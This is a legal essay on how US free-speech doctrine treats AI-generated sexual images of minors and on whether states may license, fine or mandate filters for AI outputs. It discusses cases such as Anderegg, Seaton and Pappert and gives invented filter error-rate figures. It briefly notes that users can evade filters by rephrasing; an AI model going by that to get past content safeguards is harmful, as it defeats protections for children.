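In the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the picture was not obscene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, a publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer challenged the law, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

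In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck the provision down. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, pointed out that the law covered films in which adult actors played teenagers, such as versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. The law could not be upheld as a ban on obscenity, because it ignored the *Miller* test, or as a ban on CSAM as *Ferber* had defined it. The Court also declined to make virtual CSAM a new unprotected category, as a dissenting appeals judge had proposed.

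The government had offered four arguments for the ban, all of which have returned in the AI cases.

The government argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government can't keep material from adults merely because a child may see it, and that abusers can also misuse innocent things such as candy. The government also argued that the images would whet pedophiles' appetites and lead them to commit crimes. The Court found only a "remote connection" between the images and any abuse, and said that a tendency to encourage crime isn't enough to justify a ban.

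The government's third argument was that if virtual and real images were interchangeable, ending the market for real ones required banning both. Kennedy thought virtual images were more likely to displace real ones, since few pornographers would risk prison for abusing a child if a computer could supply a substitute. Finally, the government argued that realistic fakes made it hard to prove that a photograph showed a real child. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

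Two justices were more worried about that last problem. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that technology might one day make it impossible to enforce the laws against real CSAM, and that the government might then have a compelling interest in restricting a narrow category of lawful images. He noted that the government had not yet identified anyone who had escaped conviction by claiming that his pictures were computer-generated. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban for images that were virtually indistinguishable from photographs of real children.

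### The statute Congress passed instead

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which rewrote the definition of child pornography to cover computer images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but gave defendants a complete defense if they could prove that no actual minor was used. Hall and Carpenter quote the Senate committee, which said it had written the bill to comply with the 2002 decision and believed that entirely virtual images would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future.

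The second approach was a new obscenity offense, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A. It covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting, that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. The minor need not exist. Under one subsection, people who produce, distribute or receive such a depiction, or possess it in order to distribute it, face the same penalties as for real CSAM. Another subsection punishes simple possession.

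An alternative version of the Section 1466A offense requires a depiction of sexual intercourse that lacks serious value. It includes only one of *Miller*'s three conditions and doesn't mention prurience or community standards, so it is much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A federal trial court in Iowa held it overbroad in *United States v. Handley* (2008), but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an overbreadth challenge to it in 2011. Prosecutors who rely on the full obscenity test avoid that dispute.

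They have used it against makers of AI images. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man who had received real CSAM and produced obscene AI images showing female celebrities as minors, according to the Justice Department.

### A real child's face in an altered picture

A picture of a real child altered to look sexual falls between a photograph of actual abuse and an image of an invented child. The 1996 act prohibited these altered pictures too, and the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* noted at the time that none of the challengers had objected to that part. The Court therefore didn't rule on it, but remarked that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the ones in *Ferber*.

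Most federal appeals courts that have since ruled on altered pictures have followed the Supreme Court's hint that the First Amendment does not protect them. The Second Circuit upheld a possession conviction in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), in which the defendant had put girls' faces on the bodies of adult women. The Sixth Circuit ruled similarly in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a civil suit against a lawyer who testified as a technology expert. He had altered stock photographs of two girls to show courts how hard it is to tell a fake from a real image. The girls won $150,000 each. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Mecham* (2020).

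The Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction on different grounds in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where a man had put his young half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. The court reasoned that *Stevens* had tied the CSAM category to the abuse of a child, and no child had been abused to make this picture. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which it found satisfied because of the harm to the girl. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), however, New Hampshire's highest court held that the state couldn't punish a man merely for possessing such composites when the bodies belonged to adults. It reasoned that the child was harmed only if he showed them to others.

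The disagreement over *Stevens* matters beyond the outcomes of these cases. A legislature can easily ban altered pictures if they belong to the CSAM category, but otherwise each ban must pass strict scrutiny, and a ban on private possession might fail. I expect the Supreme Court to side with the majority of appeals courts on distribution, since an identifiable child suffers when classmates pass such a picture around.

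The appeals court cases all involved people who altered existing photographs. An AI model can produce a new picture that resembles a real child. Federal law covers a picture "created, adapted, or modified" to show an identifiable minor, which seems broad enough to include these pictures. The harm to the child's reputation is also the same, so the courts' reasoning should still apply as long as people can recognize the child.

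### The Anderegg decision

The leading case on images of invented children began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent AI-generated sexual images to a minor. The recipient was a 15-year-old boy, according to von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026), in *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government alleges that he made hundreds of realistic images of young children with Stable Diffusion, an image model he ran on his laptop.

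Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A and related law with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16 and possessing them. The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on August 25, 2026, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, with Judge John Lee (2026) writing for all three judges. The other charges remain, and Anderegg has not been convicted of any of them.

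The government narrowed the case with two concessions. It accepted that the images did not show any actual child and that it could not link them to one. It also said it would base the possession charge only on what Anderegg kept at home.

The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that the charge concerned interstate commerce, since Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court answered that the reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the government was still punishing Anderegg for what he had in his house. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscenity involving adults. The court found no such limit, because the ruling had depended on where the films were kept, regardless of what they showed.

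The court still had to decide whether obscene virtual images should count as CSAM, so that *Osborne* would apply. The government made essentially the same arguments as in 2002. It said that abusers could use the images to groom children, that the images made abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes made prosecution harder. It also pointed out that section 1466A, unlike the 1996 act, covers only obscene images, but the court held that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of the government's reasons for a ban.

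The 2002 decision left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. Lee compared the government's brief with its 2001 brief and found that the government had repeated its old claims without adding evidence. The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9 percent of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offense. But that figure covers people convicted over real CSAM and can't show that the images caused their conduct. In 2012, the commission wrote that most research did not find that viewing such material causes sex offenses in the absence of other risk factors.

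The judges had "some misgivings" about relying on a decision from 2002. Both sides could find support in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites. The Court noted that the internet of 2002 was closer to a prototype, but also that a precedent remains binding even when technology has changed. Lower courts have to follow a precedent until the Supreme Court overrules it.

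Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, saying courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance "if an appropriate case should arise". Others have since made the same request. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at scale, and Calvert (2026) calls on the justices in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* to clarify both obscenity and CSAM law. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a petition for rehearing or for Supreme Court review. The usual 90 days to seek Supreme Court review ended on November 23, but a justice can extend the period by up to 60 days.

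### Why Seaton came out differently

In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), decided ten months before *Anderegg*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for pictures that were plainly not of real children. Police had found three anime images on Seaton's computer in Arkansas, showing boys in sexual acts with a woman. A jury convicted him of receiving obscene images under section 1466A, and of possessing real CSAM found elsewhere on the drive. The appeals court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene pictures "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". It read the 2002 decision as a ruling about a law that did not require the images to be obscene.

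The two decisions don't directly conflict. Seaton was convicted of receiving the images, and the Supreme Court has never recognized a right to receive obscene material from someone else. The Eighth Circuit cited its decision in *United States v. Buie* (2019), which upheld the ban on possession. But Buie challenged the ban on its face, while Anderegg challenged it as applied to him, so both rulings can stand.

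In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take his case. They argued that a crude cartoon can't be obscene when no child was involved, and distinguished it from realistic AI images. In *Waiver*, Solicitor General Sauer (2026) told the Court that the government would not respond unless asked. The government often waives a response when it sees little chance that the Court will take a case. Seaton's petition would have been a poor case for deciding the AI question anyway, since nobody could mistake his cartoons for photographs.

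The distinction between receiving and possessing is less helpful for AI images, because someone who generates an image on his own laptop hasn't received it from anyone. Prosecutors can charge him with production instead. The Seventh Circuit didn't decide whether *Stanley* would protect a person who makes an obscene image at home and shows it to no one. If it doesn't, the right to keep such images will mean little to people who generate their own, because nearly all of them could be charged with production. Extending *Stanley* to private production would protect conduct that the Court had no reason to consider in 1969.

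State possession laws raise the same problem. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* identified it in a 2024 California proposal, which required the material to be obscene but made no exception for possession at home. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) predicts that *Anderegg* will prompt a challenge to Texas's law, although the Seventh Circuit's rulings bind only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

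The table sets out the law for pictures that show sexual conduct, since nudity alone is not enough.

| Image | Obscene? | Possession at home | Production and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real child | Yes | Unprotected (*Osborne*) | Unprotected (*Ferber*) |
| Real child | No | Unprotected (*Osborne*) | Unprotected (*Ferber*) |
| Real child's picture, altered | Yes | **Unsettled.** Unprotected if it counts as CSAM (*Hotaling*); *Stanley* may apply if it is only obscene | Distribution unprotected as obscenity; private production at home **unsettled** if it is not CSAM |
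| Real child's picture, altered | No | **Unsettled.** Unprotected in *Hotaling* and *Mecham*; protected in *Zidel* | **Unsettled in the Supreme Court.** Appeals courts uphold bans, either as CSAM laws or under strict scrutiny (*Anderson*) |
| No real child | Yes | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*); **unsettled** elsewhere | Distribution unprotected (*Miller*); private production at home **unsettled** |
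| No real child | No | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

A seller who falsely advertises virtual images as pictures of real children can lose First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on offering or requesting CSAM and explained that the ban covers such advertising.

The right in *Stanley* belongs to a person at home, so it doesn't protect a company that supplies obscene images to customers. A provider could still argue that it didn't know what its model had produced, since both *Ferber* and the obscenity cases require the defendant to have some knowledge. It would also have difficulty telling which row of the table an image belongs in. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn expects online platforms to report both real and computer-generated images and leave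 prosecutors and courts to distinguish them.

### Do realistic fakes justify a new rule?

Von Spakovsky and Peluso want the Supreme Court to adopt Thomas's suggestion from 2002. They argue that the government needs to ban both real CSAM and fakes that look exactly like it. A prosecutor has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a photograph shows a real child, and if fakes look the same, anyone caught with real CSAM can claim that his pictures are fakes.

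Half of Thomas's condition now seems to be met. Lee's concurrence cites a report that AI images had recently become good enough to fool the human eye. The evidence is weaker for the other half, that the technology must actually defeat prosecutions. Lee cites warnings that fakes take up investigators' time and that offenders may disguise real photographs as computer images, but he cites no case in which a guilty person went free that way. Time spent searching for children who don't exist is a real problem, but it comes mostly from images that people share or send, and the government can already punish that if the images are obscene.

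Congress has also enacted a less drastic rule. Under the 2003 definition, once a prosecutor shows that an image is indistinguishable from a photograph of a real minor, the defendant has to prove that it isn't one. That deals with most of Thomas's worry without making the fake itself a crime. But as the Court noted in 2002, a person who didn't make a picture may have no way to prove where it came from. Someone who generated it is better placed, because his computer will often hold a record. Unless prosecutors can show that this rule is failing, a complete ban on possession looks premature.

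A ban that followed Thomas or O'Connor would also have to be narrower than section 1466A, which covers cartoons and sculptures. Investigators won't mistake the boys in Seaton's anime for real children and spend time looking for them.

The Senate committee concluded in 2003 that CSAM is a byproduct of abuse and not the main reason for it, which weakens the market argument on both sides. Kennedy expected pornographers to switch to fakes once fakes were good enough, but if the committee was right, cheap substitutes won't stop many abusers. Destroying the market, which was the goal in *Osborne*, also does less good if most abusers aren't producing for it.

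Lee's concurrence ends with a newer argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. Lee suggested that if models learn from real abuse images, demand for AI-generated CSAM might increase demand for real CSAM, and the concerns in *Osborne* would return. A speaker in Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* also says that explicit material and images of children overlapped in some models' training data.

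A prosecutor could argue that a model trained on photographs of child abuse uses the children in them each time it produces a similar picture, and those children may well feel that it does. This is the most promising argument for distinguishing Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), because that decision concerned images made without any real children.

However, the link to the market is weak so far. Developers built the best-known datasets by copying images from the web, and nobody had to abuse a child or pay an abuser to supply them. A few hundred abuse images among billions may also have had little influence on any particular output. The argument has no obvious limit, since the same model uses the same training to generate landscapes. A court would need some way to tell which outputs depend on the abuse images, and the argument would fail for a model whose training data contained none.

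The case for denying First Amendment protection to an AI-generated image would be much stronger if prosecutors could connect the image to photographs of a particular victim. The image would then harm an identifiable person, as an altered photograph does. In *Anderegg*, the government conceded that it could not make this connection, and Lee wrote that the record contained too little evidence to evaluate the question.

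## Can the state license or filter AI outputs because some are unprotected?

Unprotected categories determine what speech the government may punish. Separate rules limit the procedures it may use, because a procedure aimed at unlawful speech can easily stop lawful speech too. For example, a state may imprison someone for selling photographs of child sexual abuse, but that power doesn't by itself let the state require every photographer to show pictures to an official before printing them.

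Courts developed most of those rules in cases about newspapers, bookshops, film censors and early internet companies. A state that wants AI models to produce less unlawful material can similarly require official approval in advance, punish providers for every unlawful output regardless of what they knew, or order them to install filters.

### Approval in advance

In the autumn of 1927, the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper, published nine issues accusing the police chief and other officials of protecting a gangster who controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging. Many of the articles were crudely antisemitic. A judge closed the paper under a Minnesota statute that let courts shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Its owner, Jay Near, could go to jail for contempt of court if he published a similar paper again.

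The U.S. Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional, 5–4, in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the officials could sue for libel over the articles Near had printed, but the state couldn't suppress his future issues because of his past ones. This is the rule against prior restraint, which means blocking speech before a court has found it unlawful. Hughes traced it to the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought a free press could publish without permission but had to answer afterward for anything criminal.

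Hughes also listed exceptions. The government could prevent a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, and it could act against obscene publications and incitements to violence. Obscenity and incitement are both unprotected categories today, so a state can sometimes restrain unprotected speech in advance. But somebody must first decide whether a work belongs to the category, and the later cases are mostly about who decides and how fast.

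In *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld a New York procedure that let officials ask a court to forbid the sale of an allegedly obscene book. The seller received notice, and the hearing took place one day after both sides had set out their positions. The judge had to rule within two days of the hearing, and no ban took effect before the ruling.

Maryland had a board of censors instead. Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it, and a court convicted him, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that a state may require theaters to submit films in advance, but only with these safeguards:

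- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The theater doesn't have to prove that it is protected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a license or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules may only keep things as they are, for as short a time as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Justice William Brennan wrote that because a censor's job is to censor, he is likely to care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the state's film censorship board in every reported case. In the one case that showed how long an appeal took, the film's distributor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one. Few theater owners would wait that long for a single film. Three years after Brennan's opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Chicago's film ordinance, which gave the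 city 50 to 57 days before it had to go to court.

No agency could review a chatbot's answers this way, since a popular service would produce millions of them before the first hearing. An agency might more realistically license models, testing each one and refusing a license to any that could write threats or produce obscene images. But Maryland's board withheld one film at a time, whereas this agency would withhold everything a model might lawfully write because a small part of its output could be unprotected. The agency would have to prove that the speech it withheld was unprotected, and it could not do so for nearly all of that speech.

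Some licenses don't raise this problem. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards when it issues permits for park events without regard to what people will say there. A license that depended on how well a provider protects its customers' data would be similar. A license for models with dangerous capabilities would need a separate justification, since much of the dangerous information falls outside the unprotected categories.

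### Liability without knowledge

A state could let providers release what they like and fine them for each unlawful output. The Supreme Court considered a law of this kind in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookstore, and Eleazar Smith was sentenced to jail over one book. The local courts held that it didn't matter whether the bookseller knew what was in it.

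California defended the ordinance by comparing it to food laws, which may punish a grocer for selling tainted food however careful he was. Brennan replied that the Constitution doesn't prevent a state from making grocers extremely cautious, but it does protect the sale of books. A bookseller who risks jail for any obscene book will stock only the books he has inspected, and customers will lose books that the state could not have banned directly.

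The Court reversed Smith's conviction but didn't decide exactly what a bookseller must know, or whether a state may sometimes require him to investigate further. It also pointed out that prosecutors can prove knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who saw him reading the book. Justice Hugo Black, who wanted broader protection, thought the victory was small because legislators could revive such laws by adding a few words about knowledge.

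*United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994) applied similar reasoning to CSAM. The owner of a video company had sold tapes of an actress, Traci Lords, that were made before she turned 18. Federal law punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped a sexual depiction if its production had involved a minor. Read literally, the law required a person to know only that he was shipping something. Chief Justice William Rehnquist noted that under this reading, a druggist who returned a customer's developed film without looking at it could be guilty of a felony. The Court therefore read the statute to require knowledge of both the sexual content and the performer's age, partly because a law without that requirement would raise serious constitutional doubts.

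Rehnquist also remarked that it was reasonable to make producers bear the risk of a mistake about age, because they meet the performers. A prosecutor could argue that an AI provider is a producer too, since its model makes the picture, but the reason for the rule doesn't apply. Nobody at the company meets anyone who appears in the picture, and often no such person exists. A provider is more like the bookseller, who has too much stock to read.

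The state has a better argument: a provider can run software called a classifier over every output, while Smith had to read his books himself. This weakens the objection that the law demands the impossible. But a classifier only estimates how likely an output is to be unlawful, and the provider must choose how high the estimate has to be before it refuses. Strict liability gives the provider a strong reason to set that threshold too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state fines a provider $10,000 for each unlawful output, and that wrongly refusing a lawful request costs the provider 10 cents in lost business. It would then be worth refusing up to 100,000 lawful requests to prevent one unlawful output.

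A fine that depended on the provider's knowledge or recklessness would distort the choice much less, because a provider that took sensible care would owe nothing. But if courts treated every warning from a classifier as knowledge, some providers might prefer not to run one.

### Pennsylvania's blocking orders

A required filter can affect lawful speech even when the statute covers only unprotected material. In February 2002 Pennsylvania made it a crime for an internet service provider to leave CSAM accessible through its network more than five days after an official order to block it. The law applied even if the provider had no dealings with the website and only carried the traffic. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the ACLU of Pennsylvania and a small internet company sued.

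In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that internet service providers had blocked about 1,190,000 lawful websites while trying to block fewer than 400 that showed CSAM. Judge Jan DuBois called the total approximate, and it left out a Spanish hosting service with more than 500,000 customers that Verizon had also blocked.

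The cause was technical. Every website has a numerical address, which thousands of unrelated sites may share. Most companies blocked the address because their equipment could already do it. Others blocked the domain name, which stopped every page under that name, including other people's pages. Blocking only the offending page would have avoided the problem, but no company had equipment that could do this across its network.

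Laura Blain ran websites for a community center and a charter school in rural Pennsylvania. The sites shared an IP address with at least 15,574 others, and in July 2003 her internet company blocked them all in order to block one. Nobody told her, so she spent days looking for a fault in her own site. She eventually paid another company to host the school's site.

The attorney general argued that the companies had caused the damage because they chose how to block, but DuBois disagreed. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), cable companies could comply with a federal law by fully scrambling sexual channels or by showing them only at night. Most chose the night hours because scrambling was unreliable, and the Supreme Court held the government responsible for the result. DuBois drew a general rule from this case that a state must justify a burden on lawful speech if most companies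 create that burden by reasonably complying with the law.

He didn't decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the law failed even intermediate scrutiny. Pennsylvania had no evidence that the blocking had reduced child abuse, and its officials hadn't investigated the people who made or distributed the material. Users could get around the blocks by going through another server, and a website could escape an address block by moving to a new address. The statute's text covered only CSAM, so he rejected the claim that it was overbroad on its face and instead found it unconstitutional because of what happened when companies obeyed it.

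### A filter in numbers

An AI filter would make mistakes, though it wouldn't block whole addresses. The number of mistakes depends on how rare unlawful requests are. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is unlawful, meaning that answering it would produce unprotected output that the state forbids. That makes 1,000 unlawful requests and 9,999,000 lawful ones. Suppose also that a filter blocks 99 percent of the unlawful requests and 0.5 percent of the lawful ones. It would then block 990 unlawful requests and 49,995 lawful ones, so about 98 percent of the requests it blocks would be lawful.

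The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Unlawful requests stopped | Lawful requests stopped | Lawful stopped for each unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 49,995 | About 50 |
| Filter catches all unlawful requests | 1,000 | 49,995 | About 50 |
| Filter catches only 90 percent | 900 | 49,995 | About 56 |
| Filter wrongly stops 0.05 percent | 990 | About 5,000 | About 5 |
| Filter wrongly stops 0.01 percent | 990 | About 1,000 | About 1 |
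| 1 in 100 requests is unlawful | 99,000 | 49,500 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 requests is unlawful | About 10 | About 50,000 | About 5,050 |

Catching more of the unlawful requests hardly changes the last column. If *p* is the unlawful share of requests, *d* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of lawful requests that it wrongly stops, the ratio is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp*). A good filter already has a *d* close to 1, so raising *d* can't lower the ratio much. Cutting *f* to a tenth cuts the ratio to a tenth, and making unlawful requests ten times as common has nearly the same effect. A filter is therefore much easier to defend on a service that people use largely for unlawful images than on a general chatbot.

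A second check on the blocked requests would help. If it released 98 percent of the lawful ones and kept 95 percent of the unlawful ones blocked, about 1,000 lawful and 940 unlawful requests would remain blocked. But the first filter stops 50,985 requests a day. Having a person review each one for a minute would take about 850 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time employees, who would be reading users' private conversations.

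The ratio alone can't settle the constitutional question. The 49,995 lawful requests refused are only half of one percent of all lawful requests, and a refusal usually harms someone far less than the missing websites harmed Blain. A judge might accept that burden to stop 990 images of child abuse, but not to stop 990 clumsy attempts at fraud that email companies would catch anyway. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would also have to show that a more precise filter or another measure wouldn't work nearly as well. The average also doesn't show that the mistakes would fall mostly on crime writers, nurses, police trainers and others whose lawful questions resemble unlawful ones.

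### Does the old law fit a machine that writes on request?

Near had a newspaper and Freedman had a film, but when a chatbot refuses a request, there is no finished work to suppress. A state could argue that a required filter therefore isn't a prior restraint, because it only limits what a product will do and the user remains free to write the words herself. Opponents can answer that this makes the restraint more complete, because the refused user, unlike Freedman, has no work to show a judge.

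Both arguments seem to overlook the stage at which an official makes a decision. Nobody could hold a hearing for each of 50,985 refusals a day, so the *Freedman* safeguards can't apply to single outputs. They could apply to an agency that decides which phrases or subjects every filter must block, because that would be a definite official decision that a court could review in days. A statute that only fines providers after an unlawful output isn't a prior restraint in the usual sense, and *Smith* is the better guide to it. If a statute requires a filter but leaves the details to the provider, courts would probably follow *Pappert* and ask whether the burden on lawful requests is justified.

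DuBois acknowledged that Pennsylvania's blocks weren't traditional prior restraints either, because the websites were already online, but he did require court procedures for them. A judge could issue a blocking order on probable cause alone, without hearing from the website's owner, and nobody checked later whether the page had changed. The Center for Democracy and Technology demonstrated the problem by buying a domain name that AOL had once blocked and using it for a page about the lawsuit. Like the order in *Near*, a block on a name or address stopped future speech because of past speech. A filter that checks each request separately doesn't have this defect, but a rule that suspends a user's account or blocks a person's name forever might have it.

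A refused user can also rephrase the request. People with lawful purposes may get their answer on the second attempt, which makes the burden lighter than the one in Pennsylvania. Rephrasing also helps people with unlawful purposes. If the filter in the example had an independent 99 percent chance of catching each attempt, a user who tried 69 wordings would have an even chance of getting through. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user learns from each refusal and a good filter might detect the repetition. Still, the people most determined to get unlawful material will keep trying, and some will switch to a model they run on their own computer. DuBois counted such evasion against Pennsylvania. I don't think evasion should be decisive, because a filter that stops casual offenders still does some good, but it means a state needs evidence of results and can't rely on the filter's test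 scores.

The strongest argument for a filter law is that the main providers already filter by choice. A law could require the rest to do the same, and courts could judge the law by measured error rates, which Pennsylvania never had. DuBois also found that a company can remove CSAM from its own servers without affecting anyone else's pages. A state could argue that an AI provider is in the same position because it controls its own model.

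That comparison works for some methods. A provider can match uploaded pictures against a list of known abuse images and will rarely block a lawful one by mistake. No such list exists for an image a model is about to create, so the provider has to predict whether it will be unlawful. Even after seeing the finished picture, the provider wouldn't know whether a local jury would find it obscene.

Voluntary filters are also easier to correct. A provider that refuses too many requests loses customers to one that refuses fewer, and it can quickly relax its filter. If a statute fixes the standard, every provider makes the same mistakes, and none can correct them without legal risk. The age checks in *Paxton* show that some burden on lawful users can be constitutional, but *Ashcroft* bars the state from suppressing lawful speech merely to reach unlawful speech. A filter law would have the best chance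 of being upheld if it covered only the most serious material, required only methods already shown to be precise, and excused honest errors, whether the filter blocked too much or too little.

### Pressure on private filters

The First Amendment binds only the government, so a provider may refuse any request. An official who wants to suppress an answer may therefore find it easier to pressure a provider than to pass a law.

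Rhode Island tried to filter books through a state commission, which wrote to distributors listing titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. The commission asked for their cooperation, mentioned that the police had copies of the lists and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state later conceded that some of the listed books weren't obscene. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, with no notice, hearing or court review. Rhode Island's highest court had said that one distributor, Silverstein, was "free" to ignore the letters, according to the extracts in Oxford University Press's *American Constitutionalism*. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that people don't lightly disregard an official's "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them.

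Pennsylvania officials had used much the same method. They sent internet companies about 500 informal notices and obtained only one court order, against WorldCom, the one company that had refused to comply. DuBois found the notices more coercive than Rhode Island's letters because they came from law enforcement and told companies that they "must" or "should" block a site.

*Bantam Books* still allows officials to advise a distributor in good faith on how to obey a valid law. A prosecutor can tell a provider that its image model is producing CSAM and explain which statute applies, and the warning may later help prove what the company knew. In July 2025, by contrast, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He suggested that they might have broken consumer protection law because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents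 on antisemitism. That ranking is a political opinion and fits no unprotected category.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) calls *Bantam Books* newly relevant because of recent government intimidation. The rule is clear, but it will be hard to enforce when the suppression happens through AI filters. The publishers in *Bantam Books* could see that their books had vanished from Rhode Island shops, whereas a chatbot user sees only a refusal, or a blander answer than she would have received the week before. To sue after *Murthy*, she would have to trace that change to a particular official. The provider could trace it but may not want to sue over one kind of answer.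 Only WorldCom resisted Pennsylvania's notices, and it complied promptly once a court order arrived. A legislature that wants filters could reduce the danger by requiring officials to publish every request they make about what a model should refuse.

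## Which duties on companies have been built on these categories?

Governments impose lasting duties on companies because some of the material they carry is unprotected. Texas makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Federal law makes online companies report CSAM they find, and since May 2026 it has made platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours when the person shown objects. But Pennsylvania could not make internet companies block more than a million lawful websites to reach a few hundred unlawful ones. People who want to regulate AI providers can cite the Texas and federal laws as evidence that the categories support duties on companies as well as the prosecution of individual criminals.

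### Age checks for sexual websites

Texas's H.B. 1181 covers a commercial website if more than one-third of its material is "sexual material harmful to minors". The definition applies each part of the *Miller* obscenity test from a minor's point of view, so it includes much material that adults have a right to see. A covered site must verify that every visitor is at least 18, using government identification or records of transactions such as a mortgage. A site that knowingly fails to do this can owe up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in as a result.

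The trade association that had won the 2002 case on virtual CSAM sued, along with several pornography companies. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit applied rational-basis review and upheld the age checks. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, began with *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which upheld a man's conviction for selling a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old. Under *Ginsberg*, a state may keep material from minors if it is obscene for them, even if it isn't obscene for adults. Thomas reasoned that a power to forbid something includes the "ordinary and appropriate means" of enforcing the ban. He counted asking for proof of age among those means, since Texas already requires it for alcohol, lottery tickets, tattoos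 and handgun licenses. On this reasoning, nobody has a right to see the material without first proving their age. Having to show a driver's license therefore burdens adults only incidentally, and courts apply intermediate scrutiny to incidental burdens on speech.

Thomas compared the law to the ban on destroying draft cards that the Court upheld in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Nobody has a right to destroy a draft card, so the ban only incidentally affected the speech of anyone who burned one in protest.

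Texas had asked for rational-basis review. Thomas refused because that standard wouldn't let courts strike down abusive age checks, such as requiring an affidavit from each visitor's biological parent, which Texas conceded it could not do. He rejected strict scrutiny because laws almost never survive it and it would endanger the age checks that shops have carried out for decades. Under intermediate scrutiny, it didn't matter that filtering software on children's own devices might work as well. It also didn't matter that children can find the same material through search engines, which the law exempts, or on social media, where it usually makes up less than a third of the content.

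Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the law singles out speech by its content and burdens adults who want to see it, which ordinarily requires strict scrutiny. She noted that showing an ID card at a club door is brief, but a website might sell a visitor's details or lose them to hackers. The trial court had found that age checks cost at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors, and Texas boasted that one major operator had already left the state. Kagan also cited four earlier decisions in which the Court applied strict scrutiny to laws that limited adults' access to sexual material in order to protect children. One of them, *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), concerned a federal law that she called a "near-twin" of Texas's.

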